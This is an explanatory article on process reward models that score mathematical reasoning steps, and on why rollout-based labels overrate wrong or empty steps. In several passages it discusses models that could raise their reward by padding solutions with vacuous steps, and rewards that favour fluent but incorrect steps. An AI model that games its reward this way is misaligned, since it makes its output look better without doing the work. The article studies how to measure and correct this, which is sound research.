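# Reasoning steps that process reward models score too highly

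## How process reward models score steps, and what it means to overrate one

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, normally between 0 and 1, based on the problem and the solution so far. Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, usually solve a mathematics problem by writing a chain of steps before the answer, and a chain that looks sound can contain a wrong step. Researchers use PRM scores to choose among a language model's finished solutions, to steer the model while it writes, and to train it.

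An overrated step is one whose score is higher than its validity or usefulness warrants. Overrating validity and overrating usefulness are different problems, and mixing them up causes confusion. Most of the evidence on overrated steps comes from open models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and nearly all of it concerns mathematics. Results may differ for larger models and other subjects.

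### What goes in and what comes out

The score of step t is

r_t = R(problem, steps 1 to t).

A prefix is the problem together with all the steps up to a given step t. The PRM needs the whole prefix because a line such as "so x = 4" can be correct after one set of steps and wrong after another. A standard PRM does not use the steps after t.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe the usual design. A language model processes the prefix and outputs a single number, and a fixed function squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then treats the task as classification. Every step in the training data carries a label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and the PRM pays a cost called cross-entropy:

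cost = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

For a step with the label 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. Training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over all the labelled steps is low.

When a PRM cannot distinguish between certain prefixes, the score that minimizes average loss on them is the share labeled 1. If nine in ten of these prefixes are labeled 1 but only seven in ten should be, the best score is still 0.9. Training therefore moves a PRM's scores towards its labels, including the wrong ones. The labels come either from human annotators, as in OpenAI's dataset PRM800K, or from sampling continuations of the prefix and checking whether they reach the known answer.

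PRMs differ in how they produce scores. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 to predict one extra token after each step, so that a single pass over a solution yields all its scores. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, took open models of 7 and 72 billion parameters and replaced the part that predicts the next word with two small layers that output a number. Some newer PRMs, which Zheng and colleagues call generative, write a short critique of the step before scoring it, often using the probability of the word "yes" relative to "no" as the score.

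What counts as a step is a convention. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines, so a single step may contain both a correct claim and a false one.

An outcome reward model, the older alternative, scores a whole solution. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the final answer is correct, so every token of a solution has the same target, and a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as a good example. A PRM can in principle locate the mistake in such a solution. On recent exam questions in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, each model chose from 100 solutions per question. Their PRM picked a correct one for 72.9% of the questions and their outcome model for 63.8%, though they caution that the two models' training sets are not directly comparable.

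In practice, the two types are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Zhang and colleagues scored prefixes of solutions with a 72-billion-parameter outcome model that had never trained on step labels. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, it outperformed seven of the eleven PRMs in their comparison. All seven were far smaller, so size may explain much of the difference. Still, training on step labels alone does not guarantee that a model judges steps well.

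PRMs have three main uses. In Best-of-N, a language model writes N solutions and the PRM's scores determine which one to keep. In guided search, the PRM scores partial solutions, and a program extends the promising ones and drops the rest. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the model starts again from the lowest-scoring step. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, and training makes the language model more likely to write whatever scored well. An overrated step can therefore cause a flawed solution to be chosen in Best-of-N, a search to keep extending a partial solution it should drop, or a model to learn to produce more steps of the same kind.

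PRMs are an active research subject in 2026, but in training they compete with a simpler reward, for which a program checks only the final answer. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) call training on such checked rewards "a core driver of progress" in reasoning models, and they use a PRM only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. Which reward works better is still unsettled. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to an average of 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with PRM rewards, against 43.9% with checked answers.

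Best-of-N needs one number per solution, so users combine the step scores by taking the minimum, mean, product or last score. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score works best for PRMs trained on labels from sampled continuations, while the minimum and product work better for PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language model judge.

### What a high score can mean

The formula for r_t does not define what a high score means. Zheng and colleagues write that a PRM may predict "correctness, plausibility, or progress", which are three different properties. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, tried to organize the field's terms by distinguishing a step's truth given the problem, its logical link to earlier steps, its coherence with them, and its utility for reaching the answer. They note that researchers use "utility" to mean either progress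 along a correct solution or the chance of arriving at the right answer.

For the study of overrating, four standards are enough:

- A step is valid if it is true and follows from the problem and the steps before it.
- A step is useful if it is valid and also brings the solution closer to the answer.
- The answer is still likely if some given language model, called the completer, has a good chance of reaching it from the prefix. This probability is the value of the prefix. It depends on the completer, because a strong model can recover from a blunder that would sink a weak one.
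- A step reads well if it has the grammar, notation and connecting words of competent mathematical prose.

Nobody deliberately trains a PRM on the fourth standard, but a PRM could still learn it if most valid steps in its training data read well and most wrong ones do not. According to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a central failure of training on PRM scores is that they may reward fluent but incorrect solutions.

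The difference between the first and third standards has caused the most trouble. Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, which is a settled fact, while a model that estimates the chance of eventual success is a value model and makes a forecast. Published models include both kinds. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) contrasts PRMs that classify each step as valid or invalid with OVM, which learns the probability that a partial solution ends in a correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier complain that researchers rarely say which kind a given PRM is, and routinely train on one standard and test on the other.

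That matters because, at least on hard problems, a solution can reach the right answer and still contain invalid steps. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a count from ProcessBench in which 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, contain an invalid step.

An invented problem shows how the four standards come apart. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6? The answer is 33, because there are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and both counts include the 8 multiples of 12. Suppose that a language model begins like this:

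- Step 1: "We need to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6."
- Step 2: "There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6 in this range."
- Step 3: "Let me double-check these counts. Yes, both are correct."

It then continues in one of two ways, each of them wrong:

- Step 4a: "A number divisible by both 4 and 6 must be divisible by 4 × 6 = 24, so we have counted the 4 multiples of 24 twice."
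- Step 4b: "We have counted the multiples of 12 twice. Since 12 × 8 = 98 and the next multiple is over 100, there are 8 of them."

| Step | Valid | Useful | Answer still likely | Reads well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, restatement | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2, the two counts | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3, announced check | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4a, multiples of 24 | no | no | no | yes |
| 4b, 12 × 8 = 98 | no | no | yes | yes |

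The announced check counts as valid because its only mathematical claim, that both counts are correct, is true. But it contains no checking. If step 2 had given 17 multiples of 6 instead of 16, the same words would have been false but would have read just as well.

The step about multiples of 24 is the fluent inference that does not follow, since 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. A solution that builds on this step gets 25 + 16 − 4 = 37, and a completer reaches the correct answer, 33, only if it goes back and corrects the mistake.

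The last step wrongly gives the product of 12 and 8 as 98 instead of 96. The error doesn't affect the answer, because the rest of the solution needs only the count of 8, which is right, so a competent completer would very probably go on to reach 33. The step is not useful by the definition above, because a useful step must first be valid. But it does supply the missing count, which gives some reason to call it useful and explains why value models score such steps highly.

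The final column is "yes" for all five steps, so a PRM that judged wording alone would rate them about equally. A PRM that tracked only the chance of success would do better. It would mark down the step about multiples of 24, but it would still rate 12 × 8 = 98 the same as the correct counts in step 2.

### Overrated in which sense

The first kind of overrating is giving a wrong step the score of a correct one. For example, a PRM that gives the step about multiples of 24 a score of 0.9 has overrated it, unless the score is meant to measure only style.

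A score of 0.9 for the step 12 × 8 = 98 is far too high if it measures validity, but may be about right if it estimates the value of the prefix. The false step doesn't matter to someone who only wants the answer, because the solution still ends at 33, but training a model on the scores rewards false arithmetic. Best-of-N tests cannot reveal the problem because they grade final answers, and Zhang and colleagues argue that tolerating such steps inflates a PRM's results on these tests. Because most PRMs are supposed to measure validity, it makes sense to call the step overrated and to say that validity is the standard.

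The second kind of overrating concerns steps that are valid but don't advance the solution, such as the restatement in step 1 and the announced check. Suppose a PRM gives each of them 0.97, the same score it gives the two counts in step 2. Those scores are reasonable if they measure validity, because both steps are true. They are too high only when someone uses them to measure progress.

Whether padding a solution raises its score depends partly on how the step scores are combined. Suppose a solution gains one more restatement, which scores 0.97. If the solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, it stays the same unless every other step scored higher than 0.97. If it is the product, it falls by 3%, and Lightman and colleagues note that the product is slightly biased against solutions with many steps. But if a training method sums the step scores, the restatement adds 0.97 to the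 total without advancing the solution, so a model can raise its reward by padding. Zheng and colleagues cite work that argues against summing PRM scores for this reason and recommends a form of the minimum instead.

Zheng and colleagues also claim that noisy step scores let models earn reward with "verbose but vacuous intermediate steps". Their evidence is that length varies more among single steps in PRM800K (standard deviation 71.7 tokens) than among whole solutions (50.6 tokens). This is weak support, because a wide spread of lengths does not show that empty steps score well. Finding out whether they do requires testing the scores themselves.

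Lightman and colleagues provide one direct indication of how much the second kind matters in Best-of-N. Their annotators could mark a correct step "positive" if it made progress or "neutral" if it did not, so the resulting PRM could treat neutral steps as good or as bad. With product scoring and 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, treating them as good solved 78.2% of 500 test problems and treating them as bad solved 77.4%, a difference of four problems. With minimum scoring the order reversed, with 77.6% for good and 77.8% for bad. So whether empty steps were scored as good hardly mattered for choosing among finished solutions, at least with that large model. Reinforcement learning is different because the model can respond to the scores by writing more of the steps that earn high ones.

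### Two ways to measure overrating

One way to measure overrating is to take steps with known labels and compute the PRM's accuracy separately on the correct steps and the wrong ones. Separating them is essential because, if nine steps in ten are correct, a PRM that approves every step is 90% accurate overall but catches no errors. The most important measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong steps that the PRM classifies as correct.

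ProcessBench reports a "correct" figure, the share of flawless solutions in which the PRM flags nothing, and an "error" figure, the share of flawed solutions in which it picks out exactly the first wrong step. On the Omni-MATH problems, Zhang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter PRM that they had trained on Math-Shepherd, an open dataset with labels from sampled continuations. It passed 95.0% of the flawless solutions but found the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. The PRM that the group released, which is the same size but was trained on more carefully filtered labels, scored 83.0% and 55.2%. The "correct" figure alone would therefore rank the worse model higher.

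The error figure is not exactly one minus the false-positive rate, because a PRM also fails on a flawed solution if it flags a correct step before the first error, which is underrating. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRMs also gave low scores to many correct solutions on harder problem sets. A PRM can always reduce its false-positive rate by scoring every step lower, which is another reason to read the two figures together.

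Accuracy is a limited measure of overrating. It does not detect overrated empty steps, because the restatement in step 1 is correct and a PRM that labels it correct is counted as right. It also requires a cut-off between "correct" and "wrong", so wrong steps scored 0.55 and 0.99 count as the same failure. It measures how often a PRM fails but not why. A PRM that approves the step about multiples of 24 may do so because of its confident "must be" or because it cannot do the arithmetic. Finally, the test solutions are fixed in advance. Zheng and colleagues write that "Good Classifiers do not always make Good Navigators". During search or training, a model produces solutions unlike those in the benchmark, and the measured accuracy may not hold for them.

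The other method looks for causes by changing one thing at a time. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, score a solution, edit it, score it again and take the difference:

ΔR = R(edited solution) − R(original solution).

ΔR should be close to zero if the edit leaves the solution's correctness unchanged, for instance by rewording a sentence, and strongly negative if the edit corrupts the solution, for instance by adding a false assumption or pairing the solution with a different question. Each solution is compared with its own edited version, so the topic and difficulty of the problem don't affect the result. In the invented example, one could delete the announced check in step 3, or put "clearly" in front of the sentence about multiples of 24, and see how the score changes.

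This method depends on the quality of the edits. Tiwari and colleagues had a language model write theirs, then checked that the edits meant to preserve meaning did so. This check is necessary because a rewrite can unintentionally fix a mistake or add one.

ΔR can also be zero when a step's score has changed, because of how the step scores are combined into R. Tiwari and colleagues use the last step's score as R for one family of PRMs and the minimum over all steps for another. Under the minimum, an edit that raises the score of any step except the lowest leaves R unchanged.

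A more serious problem is that ΔR measures how much an edit changes a score, but not whether the score was too high to begin with. A PRM might give the step about multiples of 24 a score of 0.90, and 0.91 once the word "clearly" is added. It is stable by the edit test, yet it has overrated the step both times. Another PRM might give the correct counts in step 2 a score of 0.60, and 0.95 with "clearly" added. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies the step correctly both times, but the shift is large enough to change which of several solutions Best-of-N keeps.

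## Monte Carlo labels and steps from which the answer can still be reached

Having people check every step of hundreds of thousands of solutions is expensive, so many open PRMs are trained on Monte Carlo labels, which a program computes without examining the step itself. A language model continues the solution from that step several times, and the program counts how many continuations end in the known answer. The label estimates the value of the prefix, which is the chance that the model reaches the answer from there, while most PRMs are supposed to judge whether the step is valid. A wrong step can therefore get a high label when the model can still reach the answer from it, and a PRM trained on such labels learns to score those wrong steps highly.

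### How a program labels a step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set the pattern for later work. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program judges a move by playing on from it many times. Their procedure needs only problems with known answers and a completer, and it labels step t as follows:

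1. Cut the solution after step t and keep the prefix.
2. Have the completer write K rollouts from that prefix.
3. Compare the final answers of the rollouts, a_1 to a_K, with the known answer a*.
4. Convert the number of matches into a label.

Wang and colleagues give two formulas for the conversion:

hard label = 1 if a_j = a* for at least one j, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (number of rollouts with a_j = a*) / K.

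If six of eight rollouts succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75. If only one succeeds, the soft label is 0.125 but the hard label is still 1.

Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer with K = 8 to label about 170,000 solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 270,000 to competition problems from MATH. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because those labels fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

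### Why the procedure credits wrong steps

Let p be the value of the prefix. If the rollouts are independent, then

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − p)^K,

and the soft label is p on average. Neither expression contains the validity of the step. An error affects the label only if it lowers p, and only by as much as it lowers p.

The invented problem from the previous section asks how many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. One wrong continuation subtracts the multiples of 24 instead of the multiples of 12. If the completer has a 10% chance of correcting the mistake and reaching 33 in each rollout, then eight rollouts all fail with probability 0.9^8, or about 43%. The step is therefore given a hard label of "correct" about 57% of the time. With 16 rollouts, this rises to about 81%.

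| Value of the prefix | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Chance that the hard label is 1.*

Although more sampling normally improves an estimate, here it makes a recoverable wrong step more likely to be labeled correct, because a single lucky rollout is enough for that label.

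The soft label avoids this flaw. For the step about multiples of 24, it averages 0.10 for any K, and extra rollouts only reduce the scatter around that average. But it doesn't help with the other wrong step in the example, 12 × 8 = 98. That error doesn't change the needed count of 8, so the completer might still reach the correct answer 95% of the time. The soft label would then be about 0.95, and the hard label would almost certainly be 1.

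On hard problems, the opposite error occurs, and a valid step is labeled wrong. Suppose a valid step opens a proof-like argument that the completer can finish only 2% of the time. With K = 8 rollouts, the hard label is 0 in 85% of cases, and the soft label is also close to 0. Raising K to 64 reduces the hard label's error rate to 27%, but a large K also credits wrong steps on easy problems, so no choice of K suits both kinds of step.

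A restatement adds nothing, so the completer should be about as likely to succeed after it as before, and the restatement gets the same label as the prefix. On a problem that the completer solves 90% of the time, an opening line that repeats the question gets a soft label of about 0.9 and a hard label of 1. On a problem that it solves 5% of the time, such a line gets a soft label of about 0.05, and a hard label of 1 only a third of the time. Both lines are equally valid and equally useless, and their labels differ because one problem is harder.

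In practice the inheritance is noisy, because the program draws fresh rollouts for each step. If a prefix has a value of 10% and the next step only repeats it, their hard labels at K = 8 disagree almost half the time. A PRM trained on enough of these labels will average out the noise, but its scores will tend towards the value of the prefix.

### How often the labels disagree with people

Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared these marks with the Monte Carlo labels. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with the human marks 86% of the time at K = 4. Agreement fell as K rose further, and they suspected false positives were the cause, as the formula would predict. Soft labels moved closer to the human marks as K rose, but PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

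The 86% is probably too high, because the completer had trained on the questions. When Wang and colleagues removed the questions behind the 160 steps from a completer's training data, its labels matched the human marks much less closely. With only 160 steps, the figure also has a margin of error of about five points either way.

Agreement is far lower on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K, whose problems come from MATH. Seven models from the Qwen family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, generated the rollouts. The hard labels' accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. It was highest with a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, and 63.1% with the largest model.

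A stronger completer does not help, which is surprising at first because Wang and colleagues had found that larger completers gave better labels. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *SCAN*. They labelled every step of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench using eight rollouts from each of four small open models. They then compared the first step with a hard label of 0 to the first step that people had marked wrong. They also had each model attempt each problem 16 times from scratch, and called the share of correct attempts its self-confidence on that problem.

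Labels that flagged an error too early came mostly from problems with low self-confidence, where the completer failed even from a correct prefix. Labels that flagged it too late were concentrated on problems with high self-confidence for a capable Qwen model, because the model repaired the first mistake and failed only after several more. For a weaker Llama model, the late labels were spread more evenly. When the flag comes late, every step between the true error and the flagged step is labeled 1, so one recoverable mistake can add several false positives to the training data.

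A stronger completer therefore reduces one error and increases the other, and which effect is larger depends on the problems. All of these completers are small by current standards. A model that routinely checks and revises its own work would reach the correct answer from more prefixes that contain a mistake, so there is no reason to expect better completers to solve the problem.

### Rollouts, a judge and people compared

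Zhang and colleagues took up the subject after their own PRMs did clearly worse on ProcessBench than one trained on the much smaller, human-labelled PRM800K. To train their PRMs, they had collected about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each, labelled each step using eight rollouts, and dropped every step after the first one labelled 0.

They blame the labels because training on rollouts turns a PRM into a value model, which predicts success instead of judging whether the step is correct. Xie and colleagues add that correctness is a property of the reasoning and should not depend on which model completes the solution.

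To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources. They labeled one set of 860,000 solutions twice, once using rollouts and once by prompting a 72-billion-parameter language model to check each step (an LLM judge). They also used the Math-Shepherd data and PRM800K.

In the table, Best-of-8 is the average accuracy on seven benchmarks when the PRM picks one of eight solutions. The ProcessBench columns give F1, the harmonic mean of the "correct" and "error" figures described earlier, which is low if either is low.

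| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench average | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| LLM judge (own data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they share the same solutions. The human labels come with different solutions and cover only MATH problems, so their better results may be partly due to the data as well as the annotators. Still, training on the human labels worked better with less than a third of the data, and it generalized to olympiad problems that the annotators had never labelled.

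On GSM8K, however, the rollout labels were the best of the four, which fits the arithmetic above. When a completer solves nearly every problem from a sound prefix, eight failures in a row are strong evidence that something is wrong with the prefix. On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH, eight failures in a row are common even when the prefix is sound. There the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' own rollouts overrated wrong steps and underrated valid ones. It found the first error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions, against 22.3% for the judge-trained PRM, and passed only 54.4% of flawless solutions, against 95.4%.

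Best-of-8 ranked the methods almost in reverse, with rollout labels first and human labels behind the judge's. The gaps are small, and none of the four PRMs beat taking the most common answer among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2. But Zhang and colleagues think the reversal is real. In Best-of-8, a PRM gets no credit for marking down a solution with a faulty step if the answer happens to be right, and can lose a point for doing so.

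### Right answers that rest on faulty steps

How much this matters depends on how often solutions with correct answers contain faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model solve problems from four sets, randomly picked solutions with correct answers, and checked them by hand. A substantial share contained a reasoning error, and the share was larger for harder problems.

They then measured how often each PRM located the error in ProcessBench solutions of this type. These solutions are the most direct test available of whether a PRM credits wrong steps because the final answer is still correct. Their PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels found 3.8% of the errors on average, their PRM trained on PRM800K found 38.2%, and no open PRM from another group averaged more than 28%. These averages are rough because they give the seven GSM8K cases the same weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH.

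A low figure could simply mean that a PRM is bad at finding errors of any kind. Setting these results beside the same models' results on all flawed solutions helps to separate the two. On the MATH part, which has 94 such cases, four PRMs trained with Math-Shepherd's method all did worse when the final answer was correct:

| PRM | Labels | Errors found, all flawed solutions | Errors found, correct final answer |
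|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | rollouts | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | rollouts | 18.9% | 9.6% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | rollouts | 21.7% | 13.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | rollouts | 21.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | people | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | rollouts and judge | 68.0% | 68.1% |

The PRMs whose training involved a person or a judge show no such drop. This fits the idea that rollout labels teach a PRM to accept errors that do not prevent a correct final answer. The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On Omni-MATH, the original Math-Shepherd PRM found 14.2% of all errors and 14.7% of errors in solutions with a correct final answer, so it shows no drop, but it found so few errors overall that there was little room for one.

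Zhang and colleagues also looked at where in a solution each PRM gives its lowest score. When the user combines step scores by minimum or product, the lowest-scoring step largely determines which solution is chosen. In four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. This happened much less often with the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released. They conclude that tuning PRMs for Best-of-N results has shifted them from judging the process to judging the answer.

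The concentration of low scores on the last step may not need tuning to explain it. After the last step there is nothing left to sample, so the value of the complete solution is exactly 1 or 0. A perfect value model would therefore give every solution with a wrong answer a score of 0 at its final step, and if the earlier mistakes were recoverable, all the earlier scores would be higher. Rollout labels should therefore produce some of this concentration. Two of the four PRMs, the EurusPRM models, did not use rollouts. Their developers derived step scores from a model trained on final outcomes, which would push the scores in the same direction.

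### Asking a second model

Zhang and colleagues address this with consensus filtering. They label each solution twice, with rollouts and with the LLM judge, and keep it only if both methods agree on where the first error is. They kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs hardly differed in Best-of-8.

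For their released models, they started with 3 million solutions and kept 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter model reached 78.3. The smaller model also scored 67.6 in Best-of-8, finally beating the method of choosing the most common answer.

The filter relies on the judge and the completer making different mistakes. If the judge overlooks an error and the completer repairs it, the step enters the data labelled as correct. Both models came from the Qwen2.5 family, so they probably share some weaknesses. The filter also discards solutions on which the judge and the rollouts disagree instead of correcting their labels. If a solution contains 12 × 8 = 98 and ends at 33, the rollouts reveal no error but an attentive judge finds one, so the filter discards the solution and the PRM is never trained on that kind of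 slip with the label "wrong". The released PRM still located 56.0% of the errors in the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, so it must have learned about such errors from other examples.

Hard and soft labels gave similar results on the unfiltered data, as Wang and colleagues had found, but hard labels were clearly better on the filtered data. Zhang and colleagues reason that a soft label below 1 on a correct step makes correct and incorrect steps harder to distinguish, and that eight rollouts give only a crude estimate.

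Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter versions of the hard label, in which more than one rollout in eight had to succeed. Results got worse with every increase in the threshold. A stricter rule credits fewer wrong steps, but it also rejects more valid ones. If at least four of the eight rollouts must succeed, a wrong step from which the completer recovers 10% of the time passes only 0.5% of the time, but a valid step from which it succeeds 30% of the time fails 81% of the time. On their data, the harm from rejecting valid steps apparently outweighed the benefit of rejecting wrong ones.

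### Correcting the rollouts themselves

Ding and colleagues object that a filter of this kind mostly passes a large judge's skill on to a small PRM. Their method, SCAN, uses no judge. It keeps only problems on which the completer has high self-confidence, since the labels are cleanest there, and it accepts solutions with correct answers as correct throughout. It spends rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. Because the first 0 tends to arrive a little late, the two steps before it are suspect, and SCAN replaces their hard labels with

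min(c / SC, 1),

where c is the share of successful rollouts after the step and SC is the completer's self-confidence on the problem.

Suppose SC is 0.8 and the step about multiples of 24 has a success rate of 0.1. If the step falls within the two-step window, its label drops from what was probably 1 to 0.125. Dividing by SC, however, can only raise a soft label. The division is meant to keep a weak completer from lowering the labels of valid steps, but it also gives a full 1 to any wrong step that leaves the success rate at or above SC.

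SCAN's 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an average F1 of 56.8 when trained on 101,000 solutions labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 59.1 when trained on 197,000 solutions from three completers. The PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The 39.2-point improvement reported in the abstract, from 19.9 to 59.1, is over a language model that Ding and colleagues prompted to look for errors, not over a PRM trained on uncorrected labels.

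On Omni-MATH, the larger SCAN model overrated steps less than the PRM800K model but underrated them much more. It found 37.8% of the errors, against 29.8%, but passed only 53.1% of the flawless solutions, against 86.3%. SCAN's design also leaves one source of overrating in place, because it trusts every solution to an easy problem that reaches the correct answer. It labels a slip like 12 × 8 = 98 as correct, without running any rollouts, if the final answer is still correct.

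Xie and colleagues try to find the recoveries directly. A 7-billion-parameter language model reads each successful rollout and decides whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. Suppose only one of eight rollouts from the step about multiples of 24 reaches the correct answer, 33, and it does so by going back and replacing 24 with 12. The ordinary rule gives the step a hard label of 1. When that rollout is counted as a failure, the label becomes 0.

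This raised the accuracy of the labels on PRM800K to between 66.7% and 69.3%, depending on the model that wrote the rollouts. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, accuracy reached 71.0% at best. About three in ten labels were still wrong, including some on valid steps from which the completer had failed to reach the correct answer.

A second stage deals with the remainder. Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the corrected labels and use it to score the training data. Where a label differs from the PRM's score by more than a set threshold, they replace the label with the score. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. On ProcessBench, the average F1 was 30.4 with plain rollout labels, 44.3 after the correction of recoveries, and 57.4 after the repeated relabelling. One example solution treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain labels gave that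 step 88.9 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 35.8.

The first stage assumes that a completer's output states its corrections explicitly. A rollout still counts as a success if it recomputes the overlap without saying so, or if the slip is harmless and never needs correcting. The second stage assumes that when the PRM's score differs strongly from a label, the score is usually right. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the first stage, but this is hard to reconcile with labels that match human judgements only about 70% of the time. If the PRM has learned a systematic bias, such as favouring fluent wording, relabelling could add that bias to the data. The gain on ProcessBench suggests that any such effect did not outweigh the method's benefits, at least for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models they trained.

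There is no reason for either stage to lower the score of a restatement, because a restatement is valid. In the example with 481, the opening line, which repeats the question, scored 93.8 with plain labels and 92.3 with the full method.

### Measuring the change instead of the level

Since a rollout label mixes the merit of a step with the promise of everything before it, one could compare the value after the step with the value before. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, do this with what they call relative progress estimation. Their ratio is

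P = MC(after) / MC(before),

where MC is the share of successful rollouts, and a step counts as correct if P is at least 0.8. They argue that a positive label should go to a step that is both correct and beneficial, meaning that it makes the answer easier to reach.

The table below applies the ratio to four steps of the invented problem, with invented values.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Chance of hard label 1 (K = 8) | Ratio | Label at 0.8 | Difference |
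|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement of the question | 0.80 | 0.80 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | correct | 0 |
| The two counts | 0.80 | 0.90 | over 99.9% | 1.13 | correct | +0.10 |
| Multiples of 24 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 57% | 0.11 | wrong | −0.80 |
| 12 × 8 = 98 | 0.90 | 0.95 | over 99.9% | 1.06 | correct | +0.05 |

The ratio handles the step about multiples of 24 well, but it doesn't catch the false product, because that step makes the answer easier to reach. The restatement also passes, because it leaves the estimate unchanged and so has a ratio of 1, above the threshold of 0.8. The rule therefore does not enforce the "beneficial" half of Zhao and colleagues' own definition.

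Raising the threshold to 1 would not fix this. The values before and after a step are both estimates, so the estimated ratio for a restatement falls above or below 1 by chance. With a true value of 0.5 and 64 rollouts for each estimate, the ratio is below 1 in nearly half of cases and below 0.8 in about a tenth. A threshold clearly above 1 would exclude restatements, but it would also exclude many good steps. For example, if the completer already solves a problem 95% of the time, no step can raise the ratio above about 1.05.

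Restating the question at the start of a solution may even look like progress. Zhao and colleagues take the value before the first step from the general 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the solutions, and the values after each step from a related model specialized in mathematics. If the general model solves a problem 50% of the time and the specialized model solves it 70% of the time, an opening line that repeats the question gets a ratio of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4.

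On ProcessBench, Zhao and colleagues got an average F1 of 75.2 using the ratio with a threshold of 0.8, 73.2 using ordinary hard labels, and 72.3 using the ratio with a threshold of 1. Using the difference between the two values instead of the ratio gave 74.1 to 74.3. Most of the two-point gain over hard labels came from GSM8K, and the ratio did slightly worse than hard labels on OlympiadBench. The gain may be small because they also applied consensus filtering with an LLM judge. This removed about 51% of the data whichever rule they used, probably including many of the errors that the ratio would have caught.

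### When value is the right target

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption behind all these repairs, that a PRM should measure validity. They want process rewards that help a language model find correct answers, and they point out that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. On this view, there is no reason to penalize 12 × 8 = 98 in a solution that is likely to reach 33.

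This argument is strong for search, where a program must decide which partial solutions to extend. That decision depends on how likely each one is to reach the correct answer, and the value of a prefix is by definition that probability. A harmless slip in an early line is irrelevant to the decision.

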